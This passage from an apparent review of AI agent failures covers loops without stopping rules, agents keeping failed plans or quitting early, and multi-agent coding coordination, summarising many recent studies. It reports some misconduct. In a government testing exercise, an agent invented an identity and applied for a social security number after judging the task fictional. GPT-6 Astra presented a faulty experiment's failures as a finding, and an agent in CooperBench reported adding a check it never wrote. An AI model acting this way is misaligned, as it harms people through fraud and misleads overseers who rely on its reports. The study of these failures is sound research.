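The best-supported diagnosis is that the harness had no effective stopping rule. Whatever the model was doing, nothing stopped it even after ten thousand calls. The pace also supports this diagnosis. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, at over $3 each. An agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action could hardly work that fast, so the calls probably ran in parallel or each attempt triggered many others.

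The model probably failed to revise as well. The formatting tool had presumably worked on earlier records, so its failure was evidence that this one was different. But Churchill's account leaves open whether software around the model retried the calls automatically, in which case the model may never have seen the errors. It also leaves open whether the agent tried thousands of different corrections, which would mean it was persisting with an approach rather than repeating an action. Only the trajectory could show what happened.

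Churchill, whose company runs agents, recommends checking a spending limit before each paid action, since a billing alert arrives only after the money is spent. At this agent's cost per call, a cap of 200 calls would have limited the bill to roughly $700. He also argues for narrower permissions. An agent that could only propose corrections would still have wasted money, but it couldn't have disrupted live transactions.

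### Software that has no way to stop

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for missing limits in the code of 6,549 public agent projects. Their program traces how one model or tool call can lead back to another. It also follows calls through the frameworks that developers use to connect agents, because these can create loops that aren't visible in a project's own code. It then checks whether a firm limit covers the entire path. The program flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

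That is 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is higher. The program missed seven cases that the researchers found later, and it doesn't check for agents that stay within their limits while achieving nothing. The study counts software that could run forever, so it doesn't measure how often runs actually do.

The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. One planning program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it can parse one, and discards the error after each failure. An assistant published by NVIDIA calls the model again whenever the answer is empty, adding an instruction to give a real answer. If the model keeps returning nothing, the conversation grows with each pass and the next call costs more. Both programs can loop without the model itself being stuck.

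In another 16 cases, a model could keep requesting tools without limit. Developers often assume that the model will eventually stop making requests. It usually does, but relying on this leaves the model in charge of stopping the loop, when a stopping rule is supposed to control the model.

Even a project with a limit can have this fault if the limit is in the wrong place. Suppose an agent is allowed up to 25 model calls per attempt, and a separate routine starts a new attempt whenever a checker rejects the result. After a hundred rejections, the system could have made 2,500 calls without any attempt exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues therefore ask whether a limit covers the whole path, not just whether one exists.

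Conversations between agents accounted for 14 cases. One agent's reply prompts the other to respond, and if neither is responsible for ending the exchange, it can continue after the work is done. The pair can be in a loop even if neither agent is stuck, because each reply may be a sensible answer to a new message. Some frameworks end a conversation when an agent writes an agreed closing phrase. A fixed limit on the number of turns works even if neither agent writes the phrase.

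The amount of text a model has to process also grows much faster than the conversation itself, because each reply usually requires the model to read everything that came before. If each message is 200 tokens, an exchange of 100 messages requires processing about 1 million tokens in total, and an exchange of 1,000 messages requires about 100 million.

### What limits and detectors can catch

The main strength of a step limit is that it ends any loop whose steps it counts, whatever the agent is doing. But it also stops agents that are still doing useful work. A limit of 200 steps would have cut short many of the loops described here, but also every year-long run of Vending-Bench 2. Limits on spending and on the rate of calls are better suited to cases like the accounting agent, whose steps were expensive and came fast.

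Duplicate detectors, such as the rule against identical calls in *Beyond pass@1*, are meant to act sooner. *TIDE*'s definition could also be used as a detector that compares the state of the environment as well as the action.

| Situation | Step limit | Same call three times in six steps | Immediate repeat of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a missing button | Stops it late | Catches it | Catches it |
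| Alternating between two pages | Stops it late | Catches it | Catches it |
| Repeating a cycle of three actions | Stops it late | Misses it | Catches it |
| Trying a new correction each time and getting the same error | Stops it late | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checking every minute whether a slow job has finished | May stop it wrongly | Stops it wrongly | Flags it wrongly |
| An outside routine that keeps restarting the agent | Misses it if the count resets | Misses it if the record resets | Misses it if the record resets |

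An exact comparison of states will never find a repeat on a web page that displays the time, because the page looks different on every visit. For agents that work from screenshots, *TIDE* avoids this problem by treating two nearly identical images as the same state. This could miss a small change that matters, such as a ticked box.

False alarms are easiest to avoid when the tool's output shows whether repeating an action makes sense. For example, the harness can allow another check when a build system returns "still running, 60% complete" and refuse one when it returns the same error again. This information could also help the agent distinguish a temporary fault from a permanent one.

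Detecting a loop does not get the agent out of it. A warning may help a model that hasn't noticed it is looping, as in the MIRAGE-Bench failures, but Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often wrote that they were looping and then carried on. For these models, the harness would need to do more, such as block the repeated action, restore an earlier state or call a person. Intervening can also add work, as it did for the household robots that completed more tasks with a monitor but needed much more effort to recover.

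Blocking a repeated action stops a loop only if the action itself is the problem. An agent blocked from using one command can often find another that does the same thing, and a detector that compares actions will then wrongly report that the loop has ended.

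## Agents that keep to a failed plan or an outdated assumption

An agent can be stuck without repeating itself. Suppose a supplier's website rejects the company card that an agent is using to order office supplies. The agent re-enters the address, splits the order in two, tries another browser and then tries a smaller amount. All four actions assume that the site will eventually accept the card, but it doesn't accept cards of that kind.

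The evidence that would expose such an assumption depends on what has gone wrong.

| What has gone wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan has failed | The agent keeps looking for a way to pay with the card | Every attempt fails at the payment step |
| A fact has changed | The agent's notes say that paper arrives in two days, but it now takes a week | A fresh check of delivery times |
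| A rule doesn't fit the situation | The agent buys the cheapest printer cartridge, as it does with pens, and the cartridge doesn't fit | Knowing what the rule was for |

A failed plan usually produces errors that the agent can read. But if an agent that orders office supplies relies on a fact that has changed, it may see no error until the office runs out of paper. If it follows a rule to buy the cheapest cartridge when that rule doesn't fit the situation, it may even record a success, because it did what the rule required.

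### One model that persists and one that gives up

The most detailed comparison of how agents handle failed plans comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In one half of the exercise, testers gave two open models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles came from two collections, Intercode (79 puzzles) and the harder Cybench (40 puzzles). Each model made ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a tool for giving up.

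The testers looked for two signs of being stuck. They counted repetitive action when an agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more turns in a row. They counted stagnant reasoning when two consecutive reasoning steps were more than 75% similar. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides what two texts share by everything the two contain:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

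If two steps contain 20 different words each and share 17 of them, the similarity is 17/23, or 74%. With 18 shared words, it is 18/22, or 82%. An agent therefore triggers the measure only if it restates its plan almost word for word, so one that rephrases the same bad idea goes undetected.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
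| Failed runs that the agent abandoned | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | About 81% | About 19% |
| Average success on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Average success on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Seah and colleagues conclude that Model F gives up, while Model E goes back to a plan that has already failed. Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens barely raised its success rate, so it wasn't running out of tokens just short of a solution. Both models had stopped gaining much from extra tokens before they reached 1 million.

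Part of the contrast may come from the length of the runs, since an agent that keeps going has more chances to repeat itself than one that quits. If both models had the same small chance of repeating an action at each step, Model E's runs would need to be about 2.6 times as long as Model F's to produce the gap in repetitive action, which is plausible. By the same calculation, they would need to be about 22 times as long to produce the gap in stagnant reasoning, so that gap is much better evidence that the models behave differently.

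The testers' evidence is weaker on why agents get stuck. In their example of stagnant reasoning, Model E wrote on two consecutive turns that it was giving up and that the system wasn't responding. That agent had dropped its plan and was failing to quit, possibly because its call to the give-up tool never took effect. In their example of repetitive action, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the puzzle was a text game, as the command suggests, walking north three times could have been a sensible way to play it.

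More varied actions didn't help Model E either. The testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls it made on Intercode rose by about 142%, while its average score fell by 39%. (The exercise's closing summary attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results consistently show it in Model E.) Randomness changes an agent's actions whether or not its plan is good, so it can make the agent abandon a sound plan as easily as a failed one.

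### Giving up too early

Giving up too early is the opposite error, and Model F probably made it. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so many of its failures were on puzzles it could solve. But nobody continued the abandoned runs, and Model F may have given up mostly on puzzles it could never solve.

Quitting can also be the right choice. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the agents had to download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser but that the agents' virtual machine couldn't reach. Both models failed all ten attempts. Persisting in that position would only use up tokens, so an agent should report the fault.

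Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible, and each attempt at the rest has a 20% chance of working. The agent can't tell which tasks are which, so it gives up after a fixed number of failed attempts. Training it to give up sooner would waste fewer attempts on impossible tasks, but the agent would also abandon more tasks it could have completed.

| Gives up after | Solvable tasks solved | Attempts spent on impossible tasks |
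|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 36% | 53% |
| 5 attempts | 67% | 60% |
| 10 attempts | 89% | 69% |
| 20 attempts | 99% | 80% |

No row is good on both counts. The agent improves on both only if it learns to recognise impossible tasks or uses its failures to choose a better next attempt.

A change to the prompt produced a similar result. When the testers added instructions to reason through the problem, Model F abandoned about 30% to 33% of its failed runs, down from about 40%, but its success rate on Intercode barely changed, from 56.5% to 55.6%.

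In one abandoned run, Model F explained that it had repeatedly submitted a whitelist as the answer and that the system had rejected it each time. It then concluded that the puzzle was too hard and gave up, apparently without finding a better idea of what the answer might be. Seah and colleagues believe that repetition often triggers Model F's decision to quit. If so, the two models may both fail to form a new hypothesis and differ mainly in what they do once they run out of ideas. Seah and colleagues' language-model scan of the Intercode runs is consistent with this, because both fixation on one approach and an inability to choose between approaches were much more common on hard puzzles.

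### Commitment to a losing choice

People sometimes keep investing in a failing choice because of what they have already invested. Organisational researchers call this escalation of commitment. Suppose an agent has used 2 million tokens on one approach. Finishing it would take another 500,000 tokens, with a 10% chance of success. Another approach would take 300,000 tokens, with a 30% chance. The agent should switch, because it can't recover the 2 million tokens either way.

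Model E's long failed runs look like escalation, but an agent that overrates its current approach would behave the same way. *BAGEN* makes this second explanation credible, because its agents were consistently too optimistic about what they still had to spend. An overoptimistic agent needs better estimates, while an agent attached to its earlier choice might do better if a fresh agent took over the decision.

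An experimenter could separate the two by stopping a run and giving several copies of the model the same files and evidence, but telling some that they had chosen the approach and others that a colleague had. If both groups continued with the approach equally often, the cause would be their judgment of the approach. If the first group continued more often, believing they had chosen it would be part of the cause. The joint exercise didn't include this comparison, so it can't show that Model E escalated in this sense.

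### When the rule changes

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard psychological test of whether people stop using a rule that no longer works. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match was right. After a while the experimenter changes the rule without saying so.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which evaluates a model called Centaur as a stand-in for human participants, distinguishes two errors in this test. A perseveration error is repeating a wrong category after negative feedback, and a set-loss error is leaving the right category after positive feedback. These correspond roughly to keeping a failed plan and abandoning a good one. Counting both prevents a model from looking flexible merely because it switches categories often.

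The results for language models conflict. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model sorted far less accurately than people did. People make fewer perseveration errors, in which they keep sorting by the old rule, once they have worked out the new one. Longer exposure to the rule didn't reduce these errors in the models or improve their accuracy.

This looks like getting stuck, but it could also mean that the models never found the new rule. Suppose there are four cards to choose from, one matching by colour, one by shape, one by number and one by nothing. A player who chooses at random will pick the old rule's card a quarter of the time, and so will make perseveration errors at a constant rate without preferring the old rule. A player stuck on the old rule would pick its card more often than the card that matches by the property that neither rule uses.

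*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion a month later. It tested models that process images, whereas *Strong Memory, Weak Control* used text, so both results may be right for the models and formats they covered.

A later design, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), makes it easier to tell a model that never found the rule from one that found it and lost it. A model completes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row, and the hard version has eight rules to complete in at most 96 guesses. The scoring treats a rule as acquired after three correct answers in a row and counts the errors that follow. The hard version also varies which cards are ambiguous. An ambiguous card can fit both the old rule and the new one, so a model that follows the old rule on such a card and is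 told "correct" has no evidence yet that the rule has changed.

The 2025 results are also poor evidence about current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. On 96% of the levels, the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model learns unfamiliar environments more efficiently than earlier models did. A model that explores this well can probably find the new rule in a card-sorting test, although learning a new rule isn't quite the same as dropping one that has just worked.

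### Tools that are no longer there

Card sorting gives clear feedback after every choice, which agents rarely get. In a test closer to ordinary work, the government testers removed either the tool for running shell commands or the one for running Python, while the prompt still told the agent that it had both. Because the prompt was wrong from the start, this tested whether the agent could correct a false belief, not whether it could notice a change during the run.

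Both models sometimes called the missing tool anyway, but they usually worked around its absence by running shell commands from inside Python or starting Python from the shell. They succeeded only slightly less often, and the effect was not significant in a statistical model of all the experiments.

Effort rose much more. Seah and colleagues report that removing the Python tool on Intercode increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. It is credible that token use rose, but not by these multiples. Model F's increase was 372 million tokens, so a 120-fold rise implies that it used only about 3 million tokens across all its Intercode runs before the removal. That total is too low, because a single run at the limit uses 2.5 million tokens and around 4% of its runs reached the limit.

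Agents did less well with a smaller mistake in one puzzle's prompt, which told them to use a file called encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py. The testers blame this error for four failures in ten attempts, although an agent could find the right name by listing the directory, and at least one did. A missing tool returns an error every time the agent calls it, but a wrong file name causes only one error, after which the agent can carry on without ever reading the file.

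### Literal-minded machines

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that carry out their instructions literally. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) attributes the danger to a system's inability to detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. The 737 MAX software failed in this way.

The agent that bought the wrong cartridge had applied its rule correctly, so it wasn't stubbornly ignoring a failure. It needed what Woods calls re-framing, which means recognising that it was in a different kind of situation from the one it had assumed. More attempts or a better record of its past actions wouldn't have helped.

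For the fraud and privacy half of the joint exercise, the testers built a simulated search tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The real site lets people limit a search to one account by typing "user:" and a name, but the simulated tool didn't support this. Agents frequently followed real-world conventions like this one instead of the rules of the tool they had. Trying such a search once is an understandable mistake. An agent is stuck only if it continues after the results show that the search doesn't work that way.

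The same tests show how much can depend on whether an agent believes its surroundings are real. When asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, one agent did so, describing the task as an exercise about a fictional character and advising the user to be responsible with such simulations. The testers counted at least seven English-language runs in which agents seemed to know that their surroundings were simulated. These agents were right, since all the tools were fake, but an agent that made the same assumption about a real application form would commit fraud while believing it was doing no harm.

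### First attempts by the strongest models

The puzzle and card tests mostly used models well behind today's best. The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

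An agent that relies on its first attempt without checking it has no evidence that its plan failed, so it doesn't meet the test for getting stuck. Its trajectory will show a task that ended too soon, with no loop or ignored error. An agent's preference for its own work is closer to commitment, but a model could also prefer its own output because the style is familiar, regardless of who produced it.

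An earlier round of the same tests provides a better example of an agent keeping an assumption despite evidence against it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

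The missing answers were evidence that the experiment was faulty. The agent reported them accurately but kept assuming that its setup was sound, so it mistook a fault in the experiment for a real finding. Neither of the government testers' measures would necessarily have caught this, because the agent could make the mistake without repeating an action or restating its reasoning. A reviewer would have had to ask whether the runs had failed for some other reason.

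### Where the past success lies

Woods and Branlat attribute getting stuck to over-reliance on past successes. A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed during a run, so any past successes it relies on must be stored either in those weights or in the text of the current run.

The agents searched GitHub using a convention that works on the real site but had never worked for them in the simulated tool, which suggests they learned it in training. They may have picked it up from documentation or from being rewarded for successful searches.

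Card sorting tests the other possibility, over-reliance on recent success, because the old rule has just earned several correct answers in the same run. Yet the models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* didn't become more accurate as they saw more of a rule. This suggests they gained little from recent success that they could over-rely on. Results from EBR-bench, a benchmark discussed in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Models that learn faster within a run, as GPT-6 Astra seems to, could become more prone to getting stuck this way unless they also learn to recognize when a rule no longer applies.

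To measure whether success within a run makes an agent slower to drop an old rule, an experimenter could let the rule work three times for some copies of a model and thirty times for others, then change it. If the second group takes longer to switch, the additional successes are causing the delay. The delay is a fault only if the feedback is reliable. When feedback is sometimes wrong, a sensible agent should need more evidence to drop a rule after thirty successes than after three.

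How to remove a habit depends on where it came from. A harness can remove what the agent learned from its recent successes by clearing the record of the run or handing the task to a fresh copy of the model. But the fresh copy has the same weights, so it will have the same habits from training and may repeat the mistake.

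## AI agents that undo each other's work

When several agents run at once, they can also work at cross-purposes. A failure fits this pattern if:

1. each agent's work does what its own instructions ask for;
2. the combined result fails; and
3. the agents could have produced work that fits together.

Agents undo each other's work when they share a goal and one damages something another has made that worked. This excludes agents with opposed goals. If one agent bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, a bad deal for the buyer isn't a coordination failure. It also excludes a team in which one agent's code never worked, and two agents in a conversation loop, which waste effort but don't damage each other's work.

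Programmers keep code in version control software such as Git, which records changes and merges the work of people who edit separate copies. If two agents change the same lines, Git normally stops and reports a conflict, which may be as trivial as two styles of indentation. Somebody has to resolve the conflict, but at least they know about it. Agents working at cross-purposes are most dangerous when the merge succeeds, because Git then gives no warning.

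### A renamed field

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested agents on a small case of this kind. A program stores the amount of each invoice in dollars, in a field called "amount". Agent A has to make it store whole cents instead, in a field called "amountCents". Meanwhile, agent B works in its own copy of the code and adds a function that totals the invoices. With two invoices, of $20 and $35, the copies look like this:

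| | Stored invoices | Function that totals them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's copy | amountCents: 2000 and 3500 | None yet | A's tests pass |
| Agent B's copy | amount: 20 and 35 | Adds up "amount" | $55, and B's tests pass |
| Merged program | amountCents: 2000 and 3500 | Adds up "amount" | There is no "amount" to add |

The agents edited different files, so Git finds no conflict. Only a test of the merged program reveals that the function reads a field that no longer exists. A crash would be better than a wrong total. If agent A had kept the name "amount" and changed only the unit, the program would report a total of $5,500, and customers might notice the error before the programmers did.

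A and B are equals, but a coordinator and its workers can also undermine each other's work. In *docs*, a report on team experiments with coding agents, ProKil (2026) describes a trial in which the agents marked all five tasks on their shared list as done but submitted no code. The team member had saved its changes in a shared folder, and the lead never combined them. This is a borderline case, because the instructions had also told the agents to write their changes to a file for submission. Once the instructions stressed that step, a team passed the same task.

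Agents can also come to work from different assumptions over time. Two agents may agree on a field name, and one may later rename it while the other keeps using the old name. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests may then apply to code that is already out of date. This resembles getting stuck, except that an agent that never hears about the change isn't ignoring evidence.

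### Pairs that do worse than one agent

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known measurement of the problem. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same program. They work at the same time on separate copies and can message each other. A pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

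Experienced programmers wrote the features and confirmed that a single program could contain them all, so the agents' goals are compatible. But the features affect overlapping code, and in 77% of tasks even the programmers' separate solutions conflict when merged.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The single agent had the same total work to do, so the difficulty of the features can't explain the gap.

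The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly affect success. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use, and the result failed. Early planning helped prevent conflicts, which occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 52% of the others.

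To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent says clearly what it is doing, and the other works as if that code won't exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner was working on a separate copy and couldn't verify the report.
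- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchange the information they need. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

The failures of expectation fit the cross-purposes pattern best. But CooperBench also counts it as a failure of the pair when one agent fails at its own job by never writing a check it promised.

Success on 46 tasks fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, all of them would work 69% of the time with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates for three and four agents are lower, which suggests that each added agent also made the others' work harder. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, shows a milder decline, from 48.8%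 with two agents to 43.1% with four. The strongest models in that test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed comparatively stable.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Later tests on parts of CooperBench used newer models in much the same arrangement.

| Model | One agent | Ordinary pair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | About 25% | Khatua and colleagues |
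| GPT-5.5 (50 tasks) | 48% | 26% | ProKil |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) | 55% | 28% | Du and colleagues |

The harnesses and samples differ, so the table can't show whether either rate is rising. But each time, the pair succeeded about half as often as a single agent, which suggests that better models alone don't fix the problem.

Letting the agents see each other's code made a much bigger difference. In ProKil's tests, GPT-5.5 pairs that shared a Git repository solved 56% of tasks, and teams with a lead, a shared task list and a shared folder solved 62%. Without the shared folder, the team's rate fell to 30%. Each arrangement ran only once, and the order partly changed on the full benchmark, where CooperBench (2026), from the benchmark's developers, reports 51% for pairs with shared Git, 56% for one agent and 61% for a team with a lead.

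In 32% of the pairs with shared Git, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying each other's changes until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost. But ProKil's report describes a pair whose code was identical because each agent had correctly merged both features.

Agents seem to coordinate better in games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, agents scored up to 21.93 out of 25, according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). Earlier language-model systems had reached 17.5 and 13.33. Only the most capable models did this well. But both players in Hanabi can see every move, while agents that edit separate copies of a program have to guess what their partners have already done.

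### Agents that take orders from different people

CooperBench's agents know they have a teammate, but programmers in a large company may have their agents work on the same code without knowing about each other. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 tasks to study this situation.

In 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces have to work together through a shared interface, as the invoices and the totalling function do. In 85 contradictory tasks, the obvious ways to carry out the two requests conflict, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. For example, two requests may each add an option at the same position in a command, and the solution is to give each option its own position.

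The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. Cost is the number of tokens used, weighted by price, relative to one agent that had both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
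| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

Success also fell for six combinations of open models and harnesses when two agents unaware of each other replaced a single agent. On average, it dropped from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

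Mediratta and colleagues also let each unaware agent run the tests for its own request and correct its code. The pairs still satisfied both requests in only 38% of contradictory tasks. A single agent with all the tests did so in 98%, so incompetence doesn't explain the pairs' failures.

Many of the failures were visible. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs where agents worked at the same time, each agent's code passed its own tests but no merged version did. Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases, so a real team would have had to redo work but would not have ended up with a broken product. The complementary tasks produced more hidden failures. In 53% of their failures, the code merged successfully but the two halves used different names, function inputs or data formats.

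Messages helped little because agents often read them too late or not at all. Most conversations on contradictory tasks covered the contested code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents never read roughly a third of the messages, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit, after which a message can only prompt a repair.

Agents that knew each other's requests did much better, apparently because they agreed on who would write the contested part. They did this in 85% of conversations on contradictory tasks. Runs with such an agreement succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

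Taking turns worked nearly as well as giving everything to one agent, because the second agent could see the first one's finished code. But on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote that code in 23% of hand-offs. When that happened, the first request succeeded in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the code survived.

Giving the second agent a history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Agents that saw the history often compared the edits with their own request and mistook them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it. So an agent needs to know why another agent made a change, as well as what changed.

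### Fuller specifications

Agents that can't see each other's choices may still produce compatible code if their instructions specify those choices. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) varied how detailed the instructions were across 51 tasks. In each task, two agents wrote different functions of the same class (a unit of code that keeps data together with the functions that use it) without communicating. The most detailed instructions described every function, named the data structures and gave examples, while the least detailed gave only the functions' names and inputs.

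With the most detailed instructions, the pair's merged code passed 58% of tests, compared with 89% for a single agent's code. With the least detailed instructions, the figures were 25% and 56%. More detail raised both pass rates by about 33 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 31 points.

Chacón Sartori had built much of that gap into the experiment. He told one agent in each pair to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up items by a label. Only the single agent saw the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. A further experiment varied who saw it, averaging over all four levels of detail:

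| | One agent | Pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor visible | 72.3% | 56.6% | 15.7 points |
| Constructor hidden | 61.1% | 41.2% | 19.9 points |

Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by 11 points and the pair's by 15. Chacón Sartori attributes the 15.7-point gap between them that remains when everyone can see the constructor to working independently. But the agents in those pairs still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, which could explain some or all of the gap. Testing pairs without those instructions would show how much.

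Chacón Sartori also had a third agent merge the two halves. With the barest instructions, its code passed 52.7% of tests, with or without a report of the conflicts between the halves. With the full instructions, it passed 88.9%, and adding the report lowered this to 82.3%. A conflict report shows that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which is right. A single agent with the full instructions passed 88.3%, so the merging agent may simply have rewritten the class rather than reconciled the halves.

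### Separate scopes and ordered merges

Muku treats coordination as scheduling. Before any agent starts, a planner lists the files that each task will write (*W*) and the files that it depends on (*R*). It then applies two rules:

- Tasks *i* and *j* can't run at the same time if they write any of the same files (*W*ᵢ ∩ *W*ⱼ is not empty).
- Task *j* must merge after task *i* if *i* writes something that *j* depends on (*W*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ is not empty).

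In the invoice example, the agents write different files, so they can work at the same time. The field rename has to merge first, and the planner tells the second agent to write its function for "amountCents". A third task that also changes the stored invoices would have to wait.

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, tests agents with this planner, with a warning that a teammate may be editing something relevant, and with no coordination. On the renamed field, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5-Codex and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every run, both without coordination and with the warning. With the planner, Opus succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all five and Haiku in three of five. In a separate test, all five agents stayed out of a colleague's file.

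The planner's agents had a large advantage because they knew exactly how the field would change. A detailed warning might have worked just as well without any schedule, and Muku acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the schedule. Muku also listed each task's files by hand.

Those files are hard to predict in real work. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes an attempt to have a planner divide 14 pairs of closely connected features into independent parts. Twelve of the 14 merges conflicted because it wasn't clear which code each part needed to change until the agents had written that part. Scheduling therefore suits work whose boundaries people already know, such as separate services with a documented interface.

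### Agreements that the harness enforces

In *CooperAgents*, having agents work in sequence was the best arrangement for closely connected features. The most common failure introduced by using a team was that the second agent broke the first one's feature without noticing. The developers therefore had each agent leave a runnable check of its feature, which later agents had to keep passing. On 14 pairs in which such breakage was common, successes rose from five to eight, and all three gains came from features that the second agent had previously broken. The check did not help on another 14 pairs with no such breakage, where successes went from nine to eight. Both samples are very small.

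Agents that work at the same time need agreements they can rely on before the code exists. *AECP* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) replaces free-form messages with written records that the harness acts on. An agent records the name, inputs and output of a function it will provide. The harness creates a placeholder that other agents can build on, and later rejects the finished code if it provably departs from the record. If the agreement changes, the harness stops the agents that depend on it from finishing until they have read the new version. This prevents an agent from missing the change, though it may still adapt its code badly.

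Xue and colleagues tested this with five models on three benchmarks that require building a whole program from a description. Teams with enforced agreements scored 0.52 on average, where 1 means passing every hidden test. A single agent scored 0.47, and teams that messaged freely scored about 0.41. The enforced teams used 46% more tokens than the single agent. The benefit was smaller for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.70 as a team and 0.71 alone on one benchmark, and 0.68 as a team and 0.65 alone on another. Both differences are within the normal variation between runs.

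Du and colleagues provide evidence that written rules work better when they are also enforced. They let a team of agents develop working rules, such as requiring a review of any change to an interface, and then gave those rules to new agents on a new project. The new agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. In the CooperBench comparison, pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents solved 28 of 47 tasks with enforced rules, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs. A single agent solved 26, so the pairs with enforced rules did only slightly better than one agent working alone.

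### Agents that use up a shared resource

Agents can also undermine each other by overusing a shared resource. Suppose four agents share a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to a maximum of 100. If each takes 10 units a month, 60 remain and the stock recovers fully. If each takes 15, the stock starts the second month at 80 and the third at 40, when they take the last of it. Each agent then ends with 40 units, while agents taking 10 a month would reach the same total after four months and could continue indefinitely.

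*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in a game of this kind. Players collect apples from six trees. How fast apples grow back depends on how many remain on the tree, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each group also faced random losses of apples and a program that harvested constantly.

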